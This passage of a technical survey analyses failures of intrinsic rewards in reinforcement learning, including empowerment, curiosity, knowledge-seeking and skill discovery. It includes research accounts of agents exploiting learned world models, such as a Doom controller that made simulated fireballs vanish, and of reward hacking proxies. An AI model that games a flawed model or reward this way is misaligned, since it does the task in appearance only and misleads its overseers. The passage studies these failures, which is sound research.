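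The agent's model is correct about the left booth, so the agent estimates its empowerment there as 1 bit, which is the true value. But the agent has seen panels elsewhere that look like the one in the right booth, and each button on those panels lit a lamp of a different colour. The model predicts the same four colours for the right booth, so the agent estimates its empowerment there as $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. It therefore enters the right booth in every trial, although its true empowerment there is 0 bits.

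These visits may not correct the error. Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, so the agent gets the same 2 bits whichever button it presses. Suppose it always presses the first one. The model soon learns that this button does nothing, but "nothing happens" still differs from the three other predicted outcomes, so the estimate stays at 2 bits. It falls to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits once the model has learned that two buttons do nothing, to 1 bit after three, and to 0 only after all four.

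A curious agent tests what it visits. If its reward is prediction error, it is rewarded when it presses a button and the predicted colour doesn't appear. Once the model has learned that the button is dead, the reward stops, and the agent must try another button or go elsewhere to earn more. On-policy mutual information also pushes the agent to test its options, because always pressing the same button earns 0 bits. To earn more, the agent has to vary its presses, which would reveal that none of the buttons works.

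Random moves can correct the empowerment estimate too. An agent that picks its buttons at random needs 8.3 presses on average to try all four. If it presses the first button 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise, it needs about 73 presses on average to try the other three. A neural network model might also generalise from one dead button to its neighbours. The error persists only if the agent seldom tries the other buttons and the model doesn't generalise.

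Testing takes much longer when the options are sequences of actions. Suppose the model predicts that each of the 1,024 possible codes of five presses has a different effect. The estimate is then 10 bits, and an agent entering random codes would need about 7,700 attempts on average to try them all. Because the estimate is logarithmic, it is still 9 bits after half the codes have failed.

### Does a poor model give too much empowerment or too little?

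Salge and colleagues warn in their survey that a poor model can skew an agent's empowerment estimate. The direction of the error depends partly on how the model represents uncertainty.

In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) extend empowerment from small grids with known rules to continuous states with rules the agent has to learn. They point out that empowerment always reaches its maximum when each action leads, without noise, to a distinct state. This usually happens in a continuous simulation, because even a tiny difference makes two states distinct. They therefore add a little Gaussian noise, which can represent the limited precision of a robot's sensors or movements.

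The amount of noise also determines whether a model's errors are mistaken for control. Suppose four buttons all leave a dial at the same reading, but the model predicts four slightly different readings. If neighbouring predictions are ten noise standard deviations apart, the empowerment estimate is almost 2 bits. If they are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, it is about 0.02 bits. An agent that assumes less noise than its model's typical error will overestimate its control almost everywhere.

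Jung and colleagues learned the dynamics with Gaussian process regression, which gives each prediction a mean and a variance. Far from its data, a standard Gaussian process predicts nearly the same mean and high variance for every action. If the agent treats that variance as noise, the predicted outcomes of different actions overlap, and its empowerment estimate is close to zero. This happens to be right for a dead panel, but it is about 2 bits too low for an untried panel with four working buttons, and it gives the agent no reason to go there and try them.

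An agent can also fail to recognize control it has because its data contain no example of it. In a taxi simulation with known rules, Jung and colleagues found that three-step empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats. It was higher near a waiting passenger because the pick-up action, which has no effect elsewhere, gave the taxi another way to change the world. A taxi that had to learn the rules and had tried this action only in the wrong places would probably predict no effect in the right place either.

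Learned models have still given useful results. Jung and colleagues report that the states with the highest empowerment matched the obvious goals in several standard control tasks, and that empowerment guided an agent to such goals without exhaustive exploration. But correctly identifying those states doesn't show that the empowerment estimates are accurate elsewhere. A learned model can also greatly reduce an agent's control, as it did when Levy and colleagues replaced Skillset Empowerment's perfect simulator with a learned one.

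Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, trains one model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict it from the current state alone. The empowerment estimate compares the two predictions, so errors in either model affect it. Kobayashi remarks that these errors may lead the agent to prefer states where its actions increase uncertainty, which would give the models data to learn from. This is a possible interpretation of the objective, not an experimental finding.

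In Kobayashi's method, a policy trained on a task proposes several actions, and the agent chooses among them at random, giving more weight to those with higher estimated empowerment. An overestimate can therefore change which proposal the agent takes, but it can't make the agent take an action the task policy would never propose.

### The fireballs that never formed

An early demonstration of a policy exploiting a learned model used a task reward. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a scenario based on the video game *Doom*, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

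Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A controller with 1,088 parameters then learned to play entirely inside the game simulated by the second network.

In the first experiments, the controller found two tricks that worked in the simulated game but not in the real one. In some games, it moved in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move so that it vanished.

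Ha and Schmidhuber explain that policies that exploit a learned world model usually visit states unlike those in the recordings it was trained on, where its predictions are wrong. Their controller also received the prediction network's internal state, which has no equivalent for a player of the real game, so it could learn which movements pushed the simulation into a favourable state.

To fix this, they made the simulation more random. The model gives probabilities for many possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the simulation samples from them. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

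| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random averaged 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model were no better than random play. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in the model. At 1.30, the model was so difficult that the controller learned less. Scores in the model can't be used to choose the best temperature, because they only fall as the temperature rises.

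The table doesn't directly measure the trick with the fireballs, because Ha and Schmidhuber give no separate scores for the policy that used it. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so almost any policy would have survived and the controller didn't have to discover an error.

The model's errors persisted because the controller never returned to the real game during training. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose alternating between training in the model and playing the real game, so that each new controller collects data for improving the model. They also suggest rewarding the agent for the model's prediction errors in the real environment, which would send it to places where the model needs more data.

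### When two models rank policies differently

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation by the order in which two models rank policies. Let $T$ be the real environment's transition probabilities and $\hat{T}$ the learned model's, with the same reward in both. They are exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\hat{T}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{T}}(\pi).$$

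An agent that switches from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ expects to gain but loses. The definition concerns only how the model ranks policies, so a model that overestimates every policy by 100 points isn't exploitable.

The paper proves a counterpart to Skalse and colleagues' theorem about rewards. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Restricting the agent to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this.

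Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over directly. The return is a weighted sum of the rewards, but its dependence on the transition probabilities is more complicated because changing one transition affects everything that can follow it. The new proof compares the directions of policy change that raise the return fastest under each model. If the two directions differ at some policy, some small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they agree throughout an open set of policies, the paper shows that the models must rank all policies the same way.

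Skalse and colleagues guarantee that a safe proxy reward with a different ranking exists for finite sets of policies. The paper uses a counterexample to show that this guarantee has no counterpart for learned models. Suppose an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and each state has one correct action, worth 1 point. One policy always acts correctly, a second is correct in only one of the states, and a third never is. Whatever the transition probabilities, the first policy earns the most, the second earns less, and the third earns nothing, so a learned model can't rank them differently.

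Every model therefore ranks these three policies the same way, so no safe model with a different ranking exists. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee of such a model, but it doesn't show that exploitation is inevitable on finite sets, since exploitation is impossible on this one. The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee such a model.

Every case of model exploitation also yields a case of reward hacking. Take a pair of policies that the learned model ranks wrongly, and let $F_T^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ of the real environment. Define a new reward

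$$R'(s,a) = F_T^{\pi'}(s,a) - F_T^{\pi}(s,a),$$

which is high wherever $\pi'$ goes more often than $\pi$. In the real environment, $\pi'$ earns more of this reward than $\pi$ by $\sum_{s,a} R'(s,a)^2$, which is positive. The original reward prefers $\pi$, so the two rewards are hackable.

The reverse doesn't always hold, because some errors in the reward can't be reproduced by errors in the transition probabilities. Suppose the true reward is 1 for every press of a left button and the proxy is 1 for every press of a right button. Always pressing left earns more than always pressing right under the true reward, but less under the proxy. The return of each policy doesn't depend on which states follow the presses, so no error in the transition probabilities could reverse the ranking.

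### How far ahead can an agent safely plan?

Small reversals may not matter in practice, so the paper calls two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if there are two policies such that one is better by more than $\varepsilon$ under the first model and the other is better by more than $\varepsilon$ under the second. It then examines how far ahead an agent can plan before such a reversal becomes possible.

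Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective horizon, so that a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ gives $h = 10$. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event after the same state and action. The returns of any policy under the two models then differ by at most

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}.$$

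If each model preferred a different policy by more than $\varepsilon$, the differences for the two policies would add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. They can't add up to more than $2B$, so this is impossible when $B \leq \varepsilon$. The longest horizon that meets this condition is called the safe horizon. Solving $B = \varepsilon$ for $h$ shows that it equals

$$h_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta} + \Big(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2}.$$

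For $\varepsilon = 1$, a model with an error of $\delta = 0.01$ has a safe horizon of 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon only to 101 steps. The formula is exact in that, for any longer horizon, some pair of models with the same error is $\varepsilon$-exploitable.

The guarantee depends on the model's worst prediction anywhere. In the right booth, the model assigns probability 1 to a colour that never appears, so $\delta = 1$ and the safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ is only 2 steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere. Planning within the safe horizon can still lose more than $\varepsilon$, because the model might predict almost equal returns for two policies whose true returns differ by much more. The true return of the policy it ranks highest can be up to $2B$ below that of the best policy, or $2\varepsilon$ at the safe horizon.

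### When the reward depends on the model too

The paper keeps the reward fixed and changes only the transitions. When an agent computes empowerment from its model, a wrong transition also changes the reward. Let $R_T(s)$ be the true empowerment of a state and $R_{\hat{T}}(s)$ the value computed from the model, and let $F_T^\pi(s)$ count the discounted visits to that state. The total error for a policy is

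$$\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \sum_s R_{\hat{T}}(s)\big[F_{\hat{T}}^\pi(s) - F_T^\pi(s)\big] + \sum_s \big[R_{\hat{T}}(s) - R_T(s)\big]F_T^\pi(s).$$

The first sum is the error about where the policy will take the agent, and the second is the error about what those places are worth. When the task reward is known, only the first error can occur. For the agent that always presses the first button in the right booth, the first sum is zero once the model has learned that this button does nothing. The model then correctly predicts everything the agent observes, so comparing its predictions with the agent's experience would not reveal that the estimate is still 2 bits too high at every step.

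The paper's central theorem applies to any two value functions, so it should also cover models that imply different rewards, as long as both rewards stay fixed. The safe horizon doesn't apply to such models, because its proof assumes that the rewards are the same.

The experiments on model exploitation described here, including Ha and Schmidhuber's, used task rewards, so applying their results to intrinsic rewards is an inference. The inference is reasonable for errors about where a policy leads, because a policy can exploit those errors whatever the reward is. It is weaker for correcting the model's errors. An agent pursuing a task has to carry out its plan and so finds out whether the plan works, but an empowerment-seeking agent can collect its reward without using the options it is rewarded for, so it may not find out whether they work.

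### Imagined grasps

One recent repair depended on such attempts. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a planner to improve action sequences using the outcomes a world model predicts. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to move a cube to a target. When they examined the failures, they found that one of their two world models predicted grasps that never happened. The gripper missed the cube, but in the model the cube attached to the arm anyway.

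The plan was already good according to the model, so a better search could not have solved this. Sommer and Schilling ran the planner in the simulator that served as the real environment and recorded the results, including the failures. They trained the world model further on these recordings, then retrained the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with the model that had predicted the grasps, and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the other model.

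These percentages make the task look easier than it is, because an arm that does nothing succeeds 56% of the time. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and constant success scores 100, the results rose from 83.4 to 88.6 and from 66.6 to 84.8. Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds of repair and reported whichever did better on separate validation tasks. They report seeing far fewer imagined grasps afterwards but give no count, so some of the improvement may have come from more training data.

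The repair worked on the grasps because the planner tried them, and each miss became a training example. An agent seeking empowerment might only move its gripper close to the cube, where the model predicts that it could pick the cube up, and never record a miss because it never tries the grasp.

### A small gap between predicted and actual return

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, found little sign of exploitation in another planner, which simulates five action sequences and adjusts each in the direction that raises its predicted return. The planner carries out only the first action of the best sequence before planning again.

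Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright. Across three training runs, with ten test episodes each, the differences were "quite small". They think this is probably because the planner looked only 15 steps ahead. Frequent replanning may also have helped, since each new plan starts from what actually happened instead of from the previous prediction.

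The comparison covers one task, and they acknowledge that the models for other tasks may be less accurate. They also examined a related planner on a harder task with a simulated dog. This planner, too, relies on learned estimates of future reward. The estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end, so the planner was not simply exploiting a constant overestimate.

This kind of check is harder for empowerment because environments supply the actual return for a task reward but not the agent's true empowerment. A researcher would have to compute true empowerment from the real transition probabilities or test the available actions one by one.

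### Repair without new experience

People can sometimes notice that a world model is wrong about an action before the agent tries it. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people pairs of imagined sequences and asking which is more physically realistic. The question has to be about realism, because someone judging success might prefer a sequence in which the agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall.

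If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sequence $\sigma$, the method assumes that a person prefers $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma_0) - \ell(\sigma_1))}}.$$

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices more likely, which raises the probability of realistic sequences relative to unrealistic ones. To reduce the number of labels needed, RENEW usually starts the sequences in states where the models in an ensemble disagree.

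On mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the sequences' starting states were chosen at random. But each label carries much less information than an observed transition. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch without choosing starting states by disagreement, they needed about a million labels to match the accuracy from 1,000 observed transitions.

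In these experiments, a program that knew the true dynamics supplied the labels instead of people, and the researchers measured the model's accuracy rather than how well an agent performed with it. The method does help with untested options. Because it picks the actions in its imagined sequences at random, it could show someone all four buttons in the right booth, including the three that the agent never presses. But it would probably not choose that booth if every model in the ensemble predicted the same false colours.

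## Which of these failures would remain if the objective were computed exactly?

An agent with a perfect world model would know that the buttons in the right booth do nothing, so it would enter the left one. But an agent that is rewarded for prediction error would keep watching static even if it knew the exact probability of every pixel. One way to tell estimator error from a poor objective is to keep the reward formula, replace everything the agent learns or samples with its exact value, and work out what the best policy does. If that policy still behaves badly, the objective is at fault and better estimation can't fix it.

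### Ideal agents and noise

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an ideal knowledge-seeking agent called KL-KSA. The agent has a list of environments it might be in, updates its belief in each one exactly by Bayes' rule, and plans to learn as much as possible about the true one. The paper proves that the agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it could never leave.

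Two related agents, Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA, seek surprise instead. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis by John Aslanides, defines their rewards using $q$, the probability the agent had given to what it then observed. Shannon-KSA earns $-\log_2 q$ and Square-KSA earns $-q$, so both earn more from observations they thought unlikely. Both do well in deterministic environments, but in general they fail in random ones. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts the surprise-seeking agent from working out which environment it is in.

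Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left one tosses a coin the agent knows is fair. The right one either always lights a lamp or never does, and the agent gives "always" a probability of 3/4. The left button has an expected surprise of 1 bit on every press. The right button has an expected surprise of 0.81 bits on the first press and none after that. Shannon-KSA therefore presses the left button forever and never learns whether the right one lights the lamp.

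KL-KSA presses the right button first. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives its expected information gain as

$$\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, D_{\text{KL}}(\nu \,\|\, \xi),$$

where $\nu$ is the prediction of one possible environment, $w_\nu$ is the agent's belief in that environment, and $\xi$ is the average prediction over all of them. For the coin, every possible environment makes the same prediction, so each divergence is zero. For the lamp, the sum is $\frac{3}{4}\log_2\frac{4}{3} + \frac{1}{4}\log_2 4 \approx 0.81$ bits.

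The uncertainty about the lamp is all epistemic, and the uncertainty about the coin is all aleatoric. In a deterministic environment all uncertainty is epistemic, so expected surprise equals expected information gain, which is why Shannon-KSA does well there. Both agents in this example know all the relevant probabilities, so the difference between them comes entirely from the reward.

Orseau and colleagues also prove that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. This result covers what the agent could still do from its current position, but not opportunities it has already given up.

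### The alarm that may never ring

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, built an environment around such a lost opportunity. A machine has a display that shows a digit and a colour, and an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first action permanently puts the machine into one of two modes.

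In inspection mode, the agent learns from the first digit whether the alarm will ever ring. The colour beside it is random. After that the display stays off.

In play mode, the first digit and colour are both random and independent of the alarm. The display then stays on. The agent chooses each later digit by pressing one of two buttons, and a fair coin flip determines the colour.

After the first step, the agent alternates between observing the display and observing whether the alarm is ringing. It can hear the alarm in both modes, and it knows from the start how the display works. It is uncertain only about whether and when the alarm will ring. It assigns a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on.

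Viteri and colleagues say that one policy dominates another if its history, perhaps with the help of some coin tosses, can be used to generate imitation histories of the other policy. The imitations must match the other policy's probabilities in every possible world, and must be generated without knowing which world is real. The match can be approximate if it can be made as close as desired, and imitating a shorter history may require a longer one. Dominance is strict if the second policy can't imitate the first.

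An inspecting agent can imitate a playing one. It copies the alarm observations from its own history, follows the other policy's rule for pressing buttons, and tosses coins for the colours. A playing agent can't imitate an inspecting one, because it lacks the answer that inspection gives at the start. If the alarm hasn't rung after a million steps, it may never ring, or it may ring later. The playing agent has seen the same thing in both cases, so it must give the answer "it will ring" with the same probability $p$ in both. It is wrong with probability $p$ if the alarm never rings and $1-p$ if it rings later, and the larger of these is at least 1/2. If a policy inspects with probability $s$, the smallest possible worst-case error is

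$$\frac{1-s}{2}.$$

This standard is severe because it measures error in the worst world. After observing the alarm stay silent ten times, an agent that trusts its prior gives a later ring a probability of only 1 in 1,025, so guessing "never" would nearly always be right. On average over the prior, the playing agent's disadvantage is a delay that shrinks quickly. The permanent error of 1/2 matters to someone who wants a reliable answer even when the alarm rings unusually late.

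### What the exact optima choose

In the count bonus that Viteri and colleagues analyse, an observation that has occurred $N$ times before earns $1/\sqrt{N+1}$. After inspection, almost every observation is the same blank, so the total bonus over 10,000 steps is at most 202. An agent that keeps the display on can earn at least 278. For any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips inspection. Without a time limit, all policies earn an infinite total, so the bonus doesn't distinguish between them.

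An agent that maximises expected surprise also prefers play, at every discount factor below 1. The first observation has an expected surprise of 2 bits in both modes, although the agent learns only by inspecting. Each later look at the display adds 1 bit in play mode and nothing in inspection mode. Knowledge also reduces the inspecting agent's reward, because its expected surprise at the first alarm observation is 0.5 bits, compared with 0.81 for the playing agent. The same policies maximise the reward of Square-KSA.

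Empowerment is 1 bit whenever the action sequence ends with a look at an active display, because the agent can choose between two digits. It is zero when the sequence ends with the alarm or when the display is off. The long-run average is therefore $(1-s)/2$ bits per step, and only policies that never inspect maximise it. This holds for action sequences of any fixed length and for every discount factor below 1. Never inspecting is a failure only if the agent is supposed to learn. Empowerment measures control, so it should be higher for a display that responds than for one that is off.

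An entropy bonus for visiting states evenly can fail for a similar reason. In a separate example with three states, one action tests an unknown bit by moving the agent to whichever of two final states the bit specifies. Another action moves the agent to one of those two states at random. In any given world, the random action spreads visits more evenly, so every optimal policy chooses it and the agent learns nothing about the bit.

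Viteri and colleagues analyse the skill-discovery method DIAYN in an example with five states. From the starting state, a "read" action leads to one of two states, depending on an unknown bit. Two other actions lead to two labelled states that reveal nothing about the bit. The agent then stays in the state it reaches. It has two skills, selected by a fair coin flip, and earns a bonus for varied actions on top of the usual skill reward.

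If both skills read the bit, they end in the same state and can't be distinguished. At the exact maximum, only one skill can read it, so the agent learns the bit at most half the time. The agent can also reach the maximum without reading the bit at all, by sending each skill to its own labelled state. So even with a perfect discriminator, the agent may miss the one fact it could have learned.

### When information gain chooses well

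In the alarm example, the exact information gain favours inspection whenever the horizon is finite or the discount factor is below 1, because inspection provides information sooner. With an infinite horizon and no discounting, every policy is optimal because each eventually removes all 2 bits of the agent's initial uncertainty. Inspection removes 1 bit immediately and the alarm observations gradually remove the other, while an agent that plays gets both bits from the alarm observations.

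Viteri and colleagues prove that such ties can't occur when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each one a positive probability. In that case, a policy that strictly dominates another always has a higher undiscounted total information gain.

Discounting can remove this protection. Suppose there are two unknown bits and two doors, and the agent can enter only one door. The left door reveals the first bit immediately and nothing afterwards. The right door reveals both bits, but ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the right door is worth $2 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.70$ bits and the left door is worth 1 bit, so the agent chooses the left door even though it reveals less. The agent would choose the right door only if the discount factor were above about 0.93. This calculation uses no estimates, so better beliefs would not change the choice.

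Other measures of how far beliefs move can favour a worse policy even without discounting. In another example, the agent considers 16 worlds equally likely, each identified by four unknown bits. It can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The table gives the total undiscounted reward for each choice.

| Reward for each change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
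|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of squared changes in square roots | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The last row shows why. When the agent learns one bit, the probabilities of half the remaining worlds fall to zero and the rest double, for a total absolute change of 1. Three steps give 3. Learning everything at once lowers the probabilities of 15 worlds by 1/16 each and raises that of one world by 15/16, a total change of only 1.88. The reward depends on how many times the agent's beliefs change, so spreading out the evidence increases it. Expected information gains, by contrast, add up to the total reduction in uncertainty however the agent divides the evidence.

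The two rewards under which an agent prefers three bits come from the paper by Orseau and colleagues that introduced KL-KSA. The agent still prefers three bits for any discount factor of at least 0.9. In the alarm test, however, it chooses inspection under both rewards even without discounting, so a reward that passes one test may fail another.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that always rises when one policy strictly dominates another. It starts at 1 and subtracts a weighted sum of the errors in imitating every experiment the agent could have run. But no algorithm can calculate a score with this property for every policy, even in a simple case with two worlds. For example, a policy could run a computer program in the background and reveal an unknown bit only if the program halts. An algorithm that could score all such policies could decide whether any given program halts, which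 is impossible. In general, even this objective would need an approximation, although restricted cases may be easier.

### Skills that barely move

Skill discovery has a more practical version of the same problem. Suppose a walking robot has 16 skills, and each one holds a knee at a slightly different angle. If the sensors are precise enough, a perfect discriminator identifies the skill every time and the mutual information is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. Sixteen skills for walking to different distant places also give 4 bits, the maximum for 16 skills. The objective doesn't favour walking, and bending a knee is easier to learn.

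In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) state the general rule. For any invertible function $f$ of the state,

$$I(Z;S) = I(Z;f(S)).$$

Stretching the robot's world a thousandfold changes the distance between outcomes but not how well they identify the skill. With sensor noise, the skills would have to be further apart, but only far enough for the discriminator to distinguish them. A more accurate discriminator could even make the problem worse, because it would recognise smaller differences.

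Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that the simulated robot Ant, when trained with DIAYN or a similar method called DADS, learned to hold different postures without walking anywhere. Researchers had previously avoided this by showing the discriminator only the robot's horizontal position, which requires someone to decide in advance what the skills should change.

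Their own method, LSD, replaces mutual information with a reward for distance. Each skill is a vector $z$, and a network $\phi$ turns states into vectors of the same length. The method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))^\top z\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\| \leq \|x - y\| \text{ for all states } x, y.$$

The first expression is large when the skill makes the agent move far in the direction assigned to it, as measured by $\phi$. The condition, called a Lipschitz constraint, stops the network $\phi$ from assigning an enormous distance to a tiny movement. If $z$ has length 1, the agent can get a reward of at most 0.1 for moving a joint by 0.1 units and at most 10 for walking 10 units.

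Park and colleagues counted the floor squares the robot crossed in 200 randomly chosen trajectories, averaged over eight runs. LSD covered more squares than every other method they tested on Ant and a simulated humanoid, including methods that received only the horizontal position. Floor coverage favours a method that rewards distance, but LSD also earned the highest rewards when the researchers used the learned skills to reach chosen goals, which supports the claim that its skills were more useful for moving around.

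The new objective can also be exploited if each discrete skill is a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The average of these lists isn't zero, so an agent that finds one distant place can go there under every skill and still earn a positive average reward. Park and colleagues fixed this by replacing each zero with $-1/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of skills. The lists then average to zero, so behaving identically under every skill earns nothing on average.

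Distance can also be the wrong measure. In a task where a robot arm can push an object across a table, Park, Lee and colleagues found that both DIAYN and LSD moved only the gripper. The gripper's position counts as much as the object's, and the gripper is easier to move. They got the arm to move the object by using a learned distance that gives larger values to changes the current skills rarely produce. But this distance depends on a learned model of which changes are likely, so estimator error can again affect the reward.

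*Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) makes the related criticism that skills learned by both mutual-information and Lipschitz methods can lead to different states without giving the agent control over any particular part of the state, such as one object. The paper's method rewards each skill for changing chosen variables and penalises it for changing the others. Combinations of these skills reached about three times as many states as combinations of skills from the original methods. However, someone has to choose the variables, and that choice again determines what the agent learns to control.

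### The same information with the wrong results

Mutual information also ignores which outcome belongs to which label. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, illustrate this with a robot that assists a person. Suppose the person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the robot's interface delivers the right drink 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. The outcome then carries 0.9 bits of information about which drink the person wanted.

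If someone swaps the two drinks, a person who wants tea gets coffee 90% of the time, and a person who wants coffee gets tea just as often. The result still carries 0.9 bits about what the person wanted, but the person never gets the right drink. A decoder that always guesses the drink received is wrong every time a drink arrives. A decoder trained on the swapped interface would learn to reverse its guesses and recover the 0.9 bits, so a robot that maximised this mutual information would gain nothing by undoing the swap.

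In ordinary skill discovery, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues regard relabelling as a harmless symmetry, because the skill numbers have no meaning in advance. Relabelling can still cause a temporary estimator error. Suppose a discriminator gives the correct one of two skills a probability of 0.99, which gives an estimate of 0.99 bits. If the skills swap behaviours and the discriminator doesn't change, the estimate falls to about $-5.6$ bits while the true value stays at 1 bit. Retraining the discriminator fixes this error, but it wouldn't correct which drink a person gets.

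Exact empowerment can favour useless control too. In another example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot decides which of two sets of controls a person can use for three steps. One set lets the person flip at most one of seven switches at each step, but the switches affect nothing the person wants. The other lets the person reach their goal, whichever of four it is. The switches give $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits of empowerment, and the useful controls give only $\log_2 13 \approx 3.7$ bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would provide the switches and leave all four goals out of reach.

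This weakens the claim that empowerment resists Goodhart's law because control is useful for almost any goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed the switches to be useless, so the example doesn't show how often such a reversal occurs. They also simulated random one-step environments in which every outcome could be somebody's goal. In 57.8% of these environments, the state with the highest empowerment was also the one whose outcomes revealed the most about the person's goal. The two rankings of states were usually similar, but the top state often differed, even without useless switches.

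### Sorting the cases

"Exact values" means replacing the agent's models, beliefs, discriminators and averages with perfect ones while leaving the reward formula unchanged. The table classifies the television's false reward as a wrong objective because exact predictions would not remove it, though it counts as estimator error when measured against information gain.

| Case | Result with exact values | Cause |
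|---|---|---|
| Counting finds control in a random cell | Empowerment is 0 bits | Estimator error |
| A discriminator undervalues a new room | The new room earns its full 4 bits | Estimator error |
| A model predicts effects for dead buttons | The agent enters the other booth | Estimator error |
| A controller makes simulated fireballs vanish | The trick no longer works | Estimator error |
| A model memorises a small test set | The false progress disappears | Estimator error |
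| Random network distillation rewards fresh static | The reward is zero, for new rooms as well | Estimator error |
| Prediction error rewards static | The agent keeps watching | Wrong objective |
| Clipped progress rewards forgetting and relearning | Every cycle still earns reward | Wrong objective |
| Clipped skill rewards favour a slippery floor | The agent still prefers it | Wrong objective |
| Skills differ only in posture | The skills still earn the maximum | Wrong objective |
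| Empowerment favours useless switches | The robot still provides them | Wrong objective |
| Curiosity subtracts twice the predicted noise | Static still earns a negative reward | Both |
| An in-context learner is rewarded for better predictions | A known lamp still earns 0.21 bits per step | Both |

Each of the two cases marked "both" needs two repairs. The curious agent would have to subtract the noise only once and estimate it accurately. A longer history would reduce the in-context learner's estimator error, but only a different reward formula would stop the lamp from producing reward.
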